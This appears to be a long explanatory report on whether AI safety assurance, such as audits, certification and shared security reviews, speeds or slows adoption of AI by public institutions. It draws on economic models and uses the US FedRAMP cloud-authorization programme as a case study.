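# Does demonstrated AI safety assurance speed adoption by public institutions?

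## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an artificial intelligence system is safe or secure enough for its intended use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) breaks the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements, and communicating the result to the people who rely on it. Many governments and researchers say assurance both protects people from bad systems and gets good ones into use sooner. Other officials, and some of the companies that sell AI to governments, say the same checks mainly cause delay. Both claims apply to public institutions, meaning government departments and agencies and publicly run services such as hospitals and police forces.

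### Assurance and adoption

The simplest form of assurance is evaluation, which measures what a system does. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports that British police had the National Physical Laboratory test the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition software for its rollout. An audit covers the organisation as well as the software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a qualified party's systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor might interview an AI company's security staff and read its access logs to check the company's statement that only a small team can copy its model.

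Certification is formal recognition that a company or product meets a set standard, and it often follows an audit (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025, *AI Governance through Markets*). A company can, for example, seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been developing a scheme to vet the firms that issue these certificates. Required controls are safeguards that a rule obliges someone to put in place. US federal agencies, for example, must secure their software and document how before launch, and an official must then sign an authorization, a formal decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

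These forms of assurance differ greatly in depth and price. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for the most advanced AI companies. At the higher levels auditors take less on trust, so the work costs more and takes longer, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A supplier's self-assessment and a long inspection with access to confidential records both count as assurance, but there is no reason to expect them to affect a buyer equally.

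The term "adoption" is equally ambiguous. An institution can permit a system, buy it, deploy it to staff, and see staff use it regularly, and any of these can happen without the next, so they need separate counts. For example, a strategy memorandum from the US Department of War (2026), the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, plans to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models through a site called GenAI.mil. That figure describes deployment, not how many people use the site each week, and the memorandum orders officials to measure deployment speed and actual usage separately.

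### The case that assurance speeds adoption

The British government has built a programme on this claim. Its 2024 guidance gives two reasons why an organisation that doesn't trust AI may hold back: it lacks confidence that the system will work, and it fears public backlash or damage to its reputation. Assurance provides evidence about whether the system works and some protection against criticism. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) made this argument part of industrial policy, with £11 million for new assurance methods and a consortium to help establish an assurance profession. The motive is partly commercial. According to the government, 524 firms already sell AI assurance in the UK, and they added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024.

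The roadmap projects that this market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. In that forecast, adoption leads to growth in the assurance industry, whereas the policy's main argument is that assurance leads to adoption. Both could be true, but high levels of assurance and AI use in the same country would not be enough to show that the policy had worked.

Karner and colleagues argue that the claim applies to defence, intelligence and policing. Their briefing, from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute with support from Imperial College London, draws on 15 interviews with officials and industry providers. They identify a shortage of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure for assurance as one of the most critical barriers to wide adoption of AI in the sector. Several interviewees wanted evidence that would let senior decision-makers understand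 a system's limits before deployment, and some wanted a check on suppliers who were otherwise assessing their own products. The barrier is plausible, but this shortage holds up adoption only where somebody insists on tests. The finding supports the claim if officials insist because they want reassurance, but fits the opposing case equally well if they insist because policy obliges them to.

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed account of how audits would help government agencies. Few agencies can examine an advanced AI system themselves. A credible outside audit would let many of them rely on one shared assessment and, if something later went wrong, would document that they had taken reasonable care. It would also distinguish careful developers from careless ones who make the same promises at lower cost. (Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate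 or audit AI, and stand to gain if governments agree.) Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, make the last point using the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons": buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so sellers earn nothing extra for quality.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues put the role of uncertainty into a formula:

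RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the gain a buyer expects on average, σ(X) is the spread of possible outcomes, λ is the buyer's dislike of uncertainty, and RAV is what the purchase is worth after allowing for risk. With an expected gain of 100, a spread of 40 and a λ of 2, the purchase is worth 20. If an audit halves the spread, the purchase is worth 60, although the system itself has not changed. The formula describes firms, so applying it to a ministry requires an assumption about what officials care about. An honest audit can also lower E(X) by finding that the product works less well than advertised. Assurance should slow adoption in that case, and the slowdown should not be counted as a failure.

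Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that ordinary people cannot assess individual AI systems and do not need explanations of how they work, but do need to see expert auditors and regulators with the power to act. The British government's focus groups give this view some support, though they included only 35 members of the public. Martin Cooper reports for BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, that participants distrusted checks by profit-seeking developers and cared as much about who did the checking as about what they checked.

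Yet Knowles and Richards offer little support for the claim that assurance speeds adoption. They object to treating trust as a means to uptake, and they point out that members of the public mostly do not adopt AI themselves, since institutions apply it to them. The argument that public trust speeds government purchasing must also assume that officials are holding back because they fear a backlash, and that they would stop holding back once the public felt safe. The 2024 guidance makes this assumption, which is an empirical one and could easily be false for software that the public never sees.

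### The case that it slows adoption

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed the memorandum setting out plans for GenAI.mil. It lists authorizations, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles in contracting, hiring and data sharing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to the military's own account (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

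AI goes out of date quickly, so the Department of War does not want its forces working with models that are months or years old. It wants new models in service within 30 days of public release and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Suppliers had made the same complaint earlier. Just Security, a law and policy publication, found that most submissions to the White House's 2025 consultation on an AI Action Plan pointed to lagging federal adoption. OpenAI, which has an interest because it sells to governments, called the level "unacceptably low" in its submission. It blamed, among other things, FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can use the result. OpenAI said the process took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial equivalents, with no clear evidence of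 extra protection. Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" only while it is within a year of the state of the art. A model that went through such a review without updates would no longer qualify by the time an agency could use it.

Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, makes the most careful version of the argument in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). She starts with US information-security law, which lets software teams choose the relevant controls from a list of about three hundred. In practice, teams have to implement the whole list. A launch needs signatures from several layers of managers, few of whom can judge which controls matter, and compliance officers risk blame for omitting a control but not for delaying a project. Each layer of the hierarchy therefore applies the law more rigidly than the one above, which adds months or years to a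 project and takes effort away from real security testing.

Pahlka expected the Biden administration's safeguards for government AI to harden in the same way. The safeguards called for public consultation, and formal federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, while an AI tool can be outdated in four months. The Federation of American Scientists notes that later US rules leave more to each agency's discretion. Ann Lewis's *AI in government* similarly puts "excessive risk management" first among the institutional habits that hold agencies back.

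People who favour assurance concede much of this. The British roadmap cites a survey of the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme for IT products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost. One defence official told Karner and colleagues that co-workers see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". The briefing itself warns that a public testing laboratory could become a bottleneck. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that governance can slow deployment.

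The critics object to having to wait, but they still rely on evidence. OpenAI proposed a faster route to approval that would rest partly on an existing commercial security audit and a recent outside attempt to break in. The Pentagon memorandum calls for quick "reciprocity", under which one part of the department accepts an authorization that another has already granted. Reusing assessments in this way is the benefit that Brundage and colleagues expect from audits. The memorandum also requires new benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying AI.

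### Two effects that can point in opposite directions

Much of the disagreement arises because people are talking about two different effects. The signal effect is how much seeing proof of a system's safety changes a buyer's willingness to adopt it. The gate effect is how much forbidding use until someone supplies that proof changes the speed and amount of adoption. British ministers are mostly talking about the signal effect, while Hegseth is talking about the gate effect.

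An invented example shows how both can be right. A hundred public hospitals want software that drafts discharge letters. Fifty receive an offer from a supplier with a safety certificate, and 30 buy. The other fifty receive an offer for an equally good product without a certificate, and 20 buy. The hospitals are otherwise alike, so the certificate had a positive signal effect, raising willingness to buy from 40% to 60%.

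Now suppose the health ministry had banned uncertified software from the start, and certification takes 15 months. After one year, only 30 hospitals have bought, compared with the 50 that would have without the ban. The gate effect is negative, even though every hospital responds well to certificates.

If the uncertified supplier gets its certificate in month 15 and its fifty hospitals then respond as the others did, the total rises to 60, above the 50 reached without a ban. If the supplier finds certification too expensive and leaves the market, the total stays at 30. So whether the gate effect is positive or negative can depend on when researchers count adoptions and whether they track suppliers that left the market.

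A voluntary signal can also become a requirement. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the British government had developed a free self-assessment tool to help companies manage AI and planned to write it into public procurement policy later. Brundage and colleagues want audit requirements in public purchasing, with the strictest in fields such as health and defence. Evidence that buyers like a voluntary certificate isn't enough to justify requiring one, because a requirement imposes delays and costs on every supplier, including those whose products buyers would have accepted anyway.

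### What a fair test needs

An ideal test of the signal effect would compare similar institutions offered the same product with and without proof of safety. For the gate effect, it would compare similar institutions with and without the requirement, or track the same institutions before and after a rule change alongside others the change did not affect.

A study also needs a date for each stage of adoption, and it should measure time from launch rather than from approval. Suppose a product spends 14 months in review after launch and makes its first sale to an agency two months after approval, while an unreviewed rival makes its first sale six months after launch. The reviewed product looks three times as fast if its time is counted from approval, but it took 16 months from launch, compared with six for its rival. A study that follows only approved products will miss the gate effect and every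 product whose maker applied and then withdrew.

Causation may also run in reverse, with wide use of a product leading to its approval. A supplier with five agencies waiting to sign has more reason to pay for certification than a supplier with none. The certified product would then have more government customers even if the certificate won it none of them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite business surveys by Bain and IBM as evidence that firms that invest in AI governance can adopt AI faster. But firms that already use a great deal of AI also have more reason to build governance for it, so a survey that finds the two together doesn't show which came first. Knowing how adoption was changing before certification would help distinguish between these explanations.

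Suppliers of better products may also seek certificates more often. Advocates of audits more or less predict this, since they expect careful developers to volunteer for audits to set themselves apart. If they are right, certified products would sell better even to buyers who never looked at the certificate. Richer suppliers can also more easily afford the fee, and they have larger sales teams. Random assignment deals with both problems. Researchers would show officials the same system and randomly choose which of them see the evidence of its safety. Where that is impossible, the next best option is to study a change that suppliers did not choose, such as a sudden cut in waiting times for certification.

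The claim that checks cause delay has to pass the same test. OpenAI compared the length of two review processes, not when agencies began to use the tools. The Pentagon is waiving approvals while also spending more on computing, opening up its data and changing how it hires, so a rise in use there will not show which change caused it. Another possible explanation for slow adoption is a shortage of skilled staff. Pahlka (2024), in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, told the US Senate that the outcome would not depend primarily on how much or how little the government constrains AI. On this view, agencies lack people who can build and run the technology, and an agency short of engineers will be slow with or without an approval process.

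## How can a safety check speed up or slow down adoption?

An agency that lacks people who can build and run AI usually also lacks people who can judge it. Its suppliers know far more about their products than it does, which can stop even good products from selling. A safety check can close this gap, but it takes time and money. Its net effect on adoption depends mostly on how strict it is and how many buyers share it.

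### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained the problem using a model of the used-car market ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows a car's quality.

At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars they value at less than 1, whose average quality is 0.5. A buyer values a car of that quality at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.75, owners withdraw the better cars, and average quality falls to 0.375, which a buyer values at about 0.56. At every price, buyers value the average car on offer at less than the price, so nobody sells anything.

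In Akerlof's used-car model, the cars would sell if owners knew as little about them as buyers do. Everyone would expect a quality of 1, and any price between 1 and 1.5 would suit both sides. The buyers in the model don't dislike risk, so the sellers' extra knowledge is enough by itself to prevent the trade. A credible certificate can therefore raise sales without improving any product.

But Akerlof also lists alternatives to certification, such as guarantees and brand names, which let buyers retaliate by buying elsewhere. A ministry that has bought from the same supplier for twenty years can already judge that supplier from experience. If the lemons account is right, certificates should help unfamiliar suppliers more than established ones.

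Certificates should also matter more for properties that buyers can't easily check themselves. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, point out that outsiders can detect bias in an AI system only after many observations, and need inside information to establish how secure it is or how thoroughly the developer tested it. A certificate therefore tells an agency more about the security of a supplier's servers than about whether a tool writes decent letters, which the agency can learn from a month's trial.

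### How much a pass is worth

Suppose an agency gains 1 from a safe system and loses 9 from an unsafe one. If p is its confidence that the system is safe, adoption brings an expected gain of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9

This is positive only when p is above 0.9, so the agency adopts only if it is more than 90% confident.

An agency that is 80% confident a system is safe expects 80 of 100 similar systems to be safe and 20 to be unsafe. In this example, it needs 90% confidence to adopt. A test that passes 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones will pass 76 safe systems and 6 unsafe ones. A pass then raises the agency's confidence to about 93% (76 of 82), and it adopts. If the test passes 80% of unsafe systems, 16 of them pass, so a pass raises confidence to only about 83% (76 of 92), and the agency still refuses. With these numbers, a test has to catch about 58% of unsafe systems before a pass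 can lead the agency to adopt.

An agency that starts out 95% confident would have adopted anyway, so a pass only delays adoption. A failure on the stricter test lowers its confidence to about 58%, and it then decides not to adopt. The agency can expect a failure about 8 times in 100, so the test reduces its chance of adopting from 100% to about 92%. The test may still be worthwhile because it prevents most of the serious mistakes, which raises the agency's expected gain per system from 0.50 to 0.77, not counting any loss from the delay.

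Passing the stricter test persuades only agencies that start out between about 74% and 90% confident that the system is safe. For the laxer test, the range is 88% to 90%. The signal effect should therefore appear mainly among undecided buyers, and it should be larger for strict tests. It should also be larger when a failure would do a lot of harm. If an unsafe system meant a loss of only 1 for the agency, it would need only 50% confidence, and most agencies would buy without asking for a certificate. A study that averages over enthusiasts, firm sceptics and the undecided could find almost no effect even if the mechanism works as described.

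Honest testing also can't raise an agency's average confidence in the products it tests. If the agency that starts at 80% uses the stricter test, its confidence is about 93% after each of the 82 passes and about 22% after each of the 18 failures, so the average is still 80%. Politicians who say that assurance builds trust in AI can be right about the products that pass, but across all AI products, a test of this kind moves trust from the products that fail to the ones that pass.

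### Who pays the assessor

Buyers rarely know how often a test passes unsafe systems. Assessors may have reasons to pass such systems, because suppliers often choose and pay their own assessors, and a reputation for leniency can attract more clients. One of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, is whether certifiers report without bias, but most of the work on assessors' incentives was theoretical at the time.

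Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the question in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hired and paid themselves. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a different system. They assigned each of these a random auditor, paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, and had engineering colleges repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

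Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The share among plants over the limit must have been higher, because the 29% is a share of all audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking the measurements. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement was not just the result of selecting more honest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

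The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold in other sectors. But the experiment does show that a formal threat of disqualification, which Gujarat already had, may not be enough to keep auditors honest.

Stahl and Strausz (2017) see less need to regulate these arrangements. In their model, certification requested by the seller reveals more to the market and earns the certifier more than certification requested by the buyer, so rules about who should request it are redundant. But seller-requested certification reassures a buyer only if the certifier reports what it finds, and many of Gujarat's auditors did not.

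Lax certification can also attract the wrong applicants. Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied seals that websites display to show that they are trustworthy. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, Edelman found that 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A shopper who knew this should have become slightly more suspicious on seeing the seal. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures show that the process had some effect, but they don't show how many bad sites got through. (Edelman sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the service whose ratings the study used.)

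*The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) analysed a randomized experiment covering 9,098 visits to an online shop and found that visitors were more likely to buy when they saw a seal. A seal provider ran the experiment and stood to gain from a positive result, although random assignment makes the finding harder to dismiss. The finding also may not apply to procurement officers, who spend public money and may have to justify a purchase years later.

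Faster adoption after certification doesn't prove that the certificate contains any information. Buyers who can't tell a lax assessor from a strict one will buy sooner whichever one issued the certificate, and some will buy unsafe products. Buyers who can tell should ignore the lax certificate or repeat the assessment themselves. With assessors like Gujarat's, repeating it would be sensible, even though it looks like bureaucratic duplication.

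### Cover for officials who fear blame

A certificate can also protect the official who signs the contract from blame. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. One way to avoid blame is to shift responsibility to someone else, and an outside assessor is a convenient choice.

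Suppose an official is 92% confident that a system is safe, which is enough for the agency in the earlier example to gain by adopting it. The official's personal stakes are more lopsided, with a gain of 1 if the system works and a loss of 19 if it fails and the official is blamed for approving it. The official therefore needs 95% confidence, and refuses. If a certificate spreads the blame and cuts the personal loss to 9, the threshold falls to 90% and the official approves the system. The certificate can change the decision this way even if the official learns nothing about the system from it.

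Officials admit to making "defensive" decisions, in which they pass over the option that seems best for the organisation and pick one that gives them more personal protection. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component, and about 80% reported at least one. The paper opens with the example of a manager who has already decided what to do and hires consultants to take the blame if it goes wrong. A manager could easily use an AI audit for the same purpose.

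The managers were volunteers from a single administration, and the survey did not ask about technology purchases. About 35% of the examples they gave concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% concerned giving in to superiors. Few managers saw legal consequences as an important reason. If that is typical, a document that limits legal liability may help a nervous official less than support from their boss. A later experiment, *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with this. It presented scenarios to 315 managers and found more defensive decisions when staff did not feel safe to admit problems and their leader also lacked authenticity.

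Defensive decisions can be risky. Artinger and colleagues mention investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought assets were overpriced but bought them because everyone else was buying. Officials may likewise adopt a doubtful AI system to protect themselves if their superiors punish slowness, as Pentagon leaders now say they will.

Fear of blame can also turn a check into an obstacle. *Defensive Administration* (Battini and Decarolis) describes officials who do nothing because a useful decision might harm them personally. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that audits in Chile made public bodies less likely to buy through auctions, which are more transparent and more heavily regulated than direct contracts. Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract, and found twice as many infractions. The paper reports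 that purchasing officers saw the consequences of an infraction as severe, so they had good reason to choose the procedure with fewer rules to break.

A similar shift could follow if governments require special checks for AI. Officials might buy ordinary software instead, or describe an AI product as something else. Recorded AI purchases would then fall, partly because some AI products would no longer be recorded as AI.

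If officials care more about protection from blame than about information, any certificate their superiors recognise should speed adoption, even if the test behind it is lenient. The effect should be strongest for systems whose failures would make the news. Adoption by a respected agency should also make it easier for others to follow, with or without a certificate.

### One review for many buyers

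A shared review like FedRAMP's spares agencies a lot of duplicated work, but whether it saves an agency time depends on when that agency wants the product.

Suppose an agency's own review takes 9 months. A central review takes 12 months, and each agency then needs 2 more to check that the product suits its own systems. If the central review starts in month 0, an agency that wants the product in month t can start using it in month t + 9 by doing its own review. If it has to wait for the central review, it can start 2 months after month 12 or month t, whichever is later.

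| Month in which the agency wants the product | Ready after its own review | Ready after the central review | Time gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 14 | 5 months lost |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | none |
| 8 | 17 | 14 | 3 months gained |
| 12 | 21 | 14 | 7 months gained |
| 20 | 29 | 22 | 7 months gained |

The shared route delays agencies that want the product before month 5 but saves later ones up to 7 months. It also reduces labour with as few as two agencies, taking 16 months of work instead of the 18 needed for separate reviews. With ten agencies, it takes 32 months of work instead of 90.

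The early agencies lose time only because the rules make them wait, which is a gate effect, while later agencies gain from reuse. If the early agencies could do their own reviews in the meantime, no agency would be worse off, although the government would pay for some duplicated work.

Most of the gain disappears if agencies don't trust the central result. If each spends 6 months rechecking it instead of 2, only agencies that want the product after month 9 save any time, and they save at most 3 months. If each repeats the full 9-month review, no agency gains anything. A shared review should therefore be judged by how many agencies reuse each assessment and how long each of them takes after the central approval. A central programme with many approvals but little reuse would only have added a year. If the shared review is working, later agencies should move noticeably faster than the first.

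### Queues, fees and missing suppliers

The 12 months in that example assume that the central review starts at once. A reviewing office with little spare capacity can build up a long queue, and the wait grows much faster than the workload. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from application to decision is

1 / (capacity − applications)

with both measured per month. An office that can complete two reviews a month and receives 1.5 applications takes two months on average. If applications rise to 1.9 a month, the average is ten months. The tests are no stricter and each review takes no more work, so the additional eight months give buyers no extra information.

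If a safety check is slow because applications wait in a queue, extra reviewers should shorten the delay quickly with no loss of rigour. When the delay comes from long tests, speeding them up means accepting weaker evidence, a trade-off that economists have estimated for medical devices. If approvals become much faster but adoption doesn't change, the check was probably not the main thing holding agencies back.

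AI products also change often. Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, since a certificate from a single inspection goes out of date. But if every update needs a new review, the supplier has to queue again each time, and agencies must wait or keep using the old version.

The cost of a review also affects which suppliers apply. In theory, good suppliers should volunteer for review. Suppose five products are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to buyers, who can't tell them apart and so offer the average, 60, for any of them. The maker of the best product gains by proving its quality. The remaining four then average 50, so the maker of the product worth 80 gains by doing the same. This continues until only the worst product lacks proof, and buyers can infer its quality from that. Economists call this "unraveling", and Dranove and Jin also review why it often fails to happen.

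An expensive safety certificate can slow adoption by deterring makers of decent products from getting certified. If a certificate costs 25, the makers of products worth 100 and 80 still pay for it. The maker of a product worth 60 would keep only 35 after the fee, but can get 40 by going without a certificate, as the makers of the two weaker products do. Buyers then can't distinguish the decent product from the two poor ones. When certificates are expensive, the lack of one is therefore weak evidence that a product is unsafe. Cihon and colleagues make the related point that burdensome assessments can put off suppliers that would have passed.

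If uncertified products are banned, the maker of the product worth 60 pays for certification, because 35 is better than nothing. The maker of the product worth 20 leaves the market, which may be no great loss. But the fee is usually about the same no matter how many customers a supplier has. If certification costs $500,000 and each agency brings in $25,000 in profit, the supplier needs 20 agencies to break even. A large company can find that many, but a small firm with a good tool for inspecting bridges may have only six possible customers, so it will never apply.

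In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger found that a minimum standard may or may not leave society better off, and concluded that the lemons problem is therefore not enough on its own to justify a compulsory standard.

If fees are keeping suppliers away, the certified market should contain mostly large companies and general-purpose products, but concentration alone doesn't prove that fees are the cause. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) found that eBay sales became more concentrated among large sellers after the company introduced a new quality certificate with a clearer threshold, even though an algorithm awarded the certificate. The clearer threshold also gave sellers a reason to do just enough to reach it.

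## Did FedRAMP speed US agencies' move to the cloud?

FedRAMP put this kind of shared review into practice across the US government. Dozens of products have spread widely with the help of one shared assessment, but about four in ten products have never gone beyond a single authorization. Nobody has shown whether the programme sped up or slowed agencies' move to the cloud.

### How FedRAMP worked

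In 2010 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began requiring agencies to use cloud computing (computing power and software rented over the internet) whenever feasible. A year later it created FedRAMP to check that the services were secure. The fullest description of the programme is in *Cloud Security* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

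Even without FedRAMP, agencies had to authorize any information system, including cloud services, before using it. But each agency vetted services separately, and they sometimes interpreted the same security requirements differently, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica. FedRAMP offered one review that agencies could share. Its effect on speed therefore depends on how that shared review compares with many separate ones.

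FedRAMP sorted services into three levels by how much harm a security failure could do. The harm would be limited at the low level, serious at the moderate level, and severe or catastrophic at the high level. Police, health and financial systems typically need the high level. In April 2023, 76% of the authorizations in use at the 24 largest agencies were for moderate-level services and 17% were for high-level ones.

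A supplier began by hiring a third-party assessor, an outside firm that tested the supplier's security and wrote a report. FedRAMP had to approve these firms, but the supplier chose and paid them, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat. The supplier could then take one of two routes.

On the agency route, the supplier found an agency willing to sponsor it. The agency reviewed the assessor's report and the supplier's documents, then authorized the service for its own use. FedRAMP's office checked the documents and listed the service as authorized. Of 217 services that received or renewed an authorization between 2020 and 2022, 191 took this route.

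On the joint route, the supplier applied to a board made up of the chief information officers of the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP. The board had limited capacity and typically reviewed about three suppliers a quarter, according to *Reforming FedRAMP*, a report from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. It chose suppliers partly by how much agencies were already using them.

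After either route, other agencies could rely on the same documents instead of starting again, which FedRAMP called "do once, use many times". Each new agency still had to read the documents, decide whether the risk was acceptable and sign its own authorization, so FedRAMP's approval didn't give any agency permission to use a service. FedRAMP's *Reusing Authorizations for Cloud Products Quick Guide* explains that the agency was then supposed to review the supplier's security reports every month. An agency's own authorization allows it to use a service but doesn't mean that it does, although agencies seldom do the work of authorizing a service they don't plan to use.

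The White House's 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP says the programme's purpose is to increase agencies' "adoption and secure use of the commercial cloud", so it is fair to judge the programme on whether it sped up adoption.

### Growth in authorizations

The number of FedRAMP authorizations at the 24 largest agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019). By April 2023 it had reached 1,478. Growth slowed from about 21 authorizations a month in the first period to about 12 a month in the second. Use was also uneven in 2023, when six of the agencies had at least 100 authorizations each and 13 had fewer than 50.

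More authorizations don't necessarily mean more cloud use, because agencies also used services that FedRAMP had not authorized. OMB had made the programme compulsory but did little to check that agencies complied. In GAO's 2018 survey, 15 of the 24 agencies reported using unauthorized services. One used 90, and the other 14 used a total of 157. In late 2022, nine agencies still reported using such services. Officials at the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that some of these services met special needs and that others were in use before FedRAMP existed.

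The number of FedRAMP authorizations rises when an agency gets one for a service it already uses, even though the agency has adopted nothing new. In 2023, OMB and GSA drew up a process that would require agencies to get authorizations for services already in use. GAO found the data on how many cloud services agencies use in total too unreliable to publish, so it isn't possible to say how much of the growth in authorizations was growth in cloud use.

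Agencies' use of unauthorized services also weakens the claim that FedRAMP caused delay, because a ban causes less delay when many agencies ignore it. Some agencies that couldn't wait for authorization evidently used services without it.

### Queues, costs and reluctant sponsors

The supply of approved services was small. By mid-2024, FedRAMP had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, and had averaged fewer than 50 a year for the previous five (FedRAMP, 2025). Over 75 more services had an agency's authorization and were waiting for FedRAMP's final review. At 50 a year, that queue would have taken 18 months to clear even if no new services had joined it.

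Waits had been shorter in 2017, when a study by Coalfire, a firm that carries out FedRAMP assessments, put the average time to authorization at six months, around 60% less than in 2014 (FCW, *As FedRAMP gains speed, true sharing still lags*, 2017). The fastest growth in authorizations that GAO recorded came in the two years after this improvement. We would expect this if slow reviews had been holding agencies back, but it is weak evidence because it is a single episode and much else was changing.

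GAO's 2024 evidence on costs and delays comes from questionnaires it sent to six agencies and 13 suppliers. It chose the two agencies with the most authorizations, two with a moderate number and two with few. It picked eight of the suppliers at random from recent authorizations and added five whose services agencies used most. Two suppliers didn't reply. GAO warns that the answers can't be generalized to all agencies and suppliers. Every supplier in the sample had pursued an authorization, so the evidence leaves out firms that gave up after seeing the price or never applied.

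The agencies estimated that sponsoring one service cost them between $12,000 and $706,000. Eight suppliers estimated their own costs at $300,000 to $3.7 million. Much of this range comes from differences in what people counted. One supplier's figure of about $367,000 covered only its assessor's fee, while a small business's figure of $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. OMB had not told agencies how to track these costs, so the government can't tell whether FedRAMP has become cheaper.

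Eight of the suppliers said that meeting the technical requirements was expensive and slow. Several had built their products for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them for the government. Four had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management in a separate government version. Suppliers also complained that assessors interpreted the rules inconsistently. Agencies blamed suppliers who submitted incomplete documents and answered questions late.

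The sponsorship rule gave every agency a reason to let another go first, which can delay a product's first adoption. Four suppliers said they struggled to find a sponsor, and GAO heard that agencies wanted to use products but didn't want the expense of sponsoring them. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored. Later agencies can use the same documents without paying for most of that work, which makes adoption easier for them.

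### How often agencies reused an assessment

The case for FedRAMP rests on reuse, and the official totals look impressive. In the table below, the first total comes from Nextgov's *How FedRAMP Keeps Getting Faster* (2017), the second from FedRAMP's *Do Once, Use Many* (2020), and the third from ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Reported Increase in Reused Cloud Security Packages in FY 2021*. FedRAMP's director, Brian Conrad, gave the last at an event covered by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The 2017 total is for suppliers, and the others are for services.

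| Date | Suppliers or services | Total reuses | Average reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 86 | 492 | 6 |
| May 2020 | over 180 | over 1,500 | 8 |
| Fiscal year 2021 | 239 | 2,864 | 12 |
| A year later | 282 | 4,607 | 16 |

GAO's figures give a much lower average. In April 2023 there were 300 authorized services, and the 24 largest agencies had 1,478 authorizations, or about five per service. If one of those five was the sponsor's, each service was reused about four times on average.

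GAO left out smaller agencies, but most of the gap probably comes from what FedRAMP counts as a reuse. *FedRAMP Marketplace Explained*, a guide by Knox Systems, which sells FedRAMP services, says that a product's reuse total includes authorizations of other products that depend on it. If an agency authorizes a records system that runs on Amazon's servers, Amazon's total also goes up by one. Amazon's main US cloud had 105 authorizations in 2026 but 1,099 reuses. Indirect reuses save work, because nobody has to reassess Amazon's data centres for each product that runs in them, but the total doesn't mean that 1,099 agencies chose Amazon.

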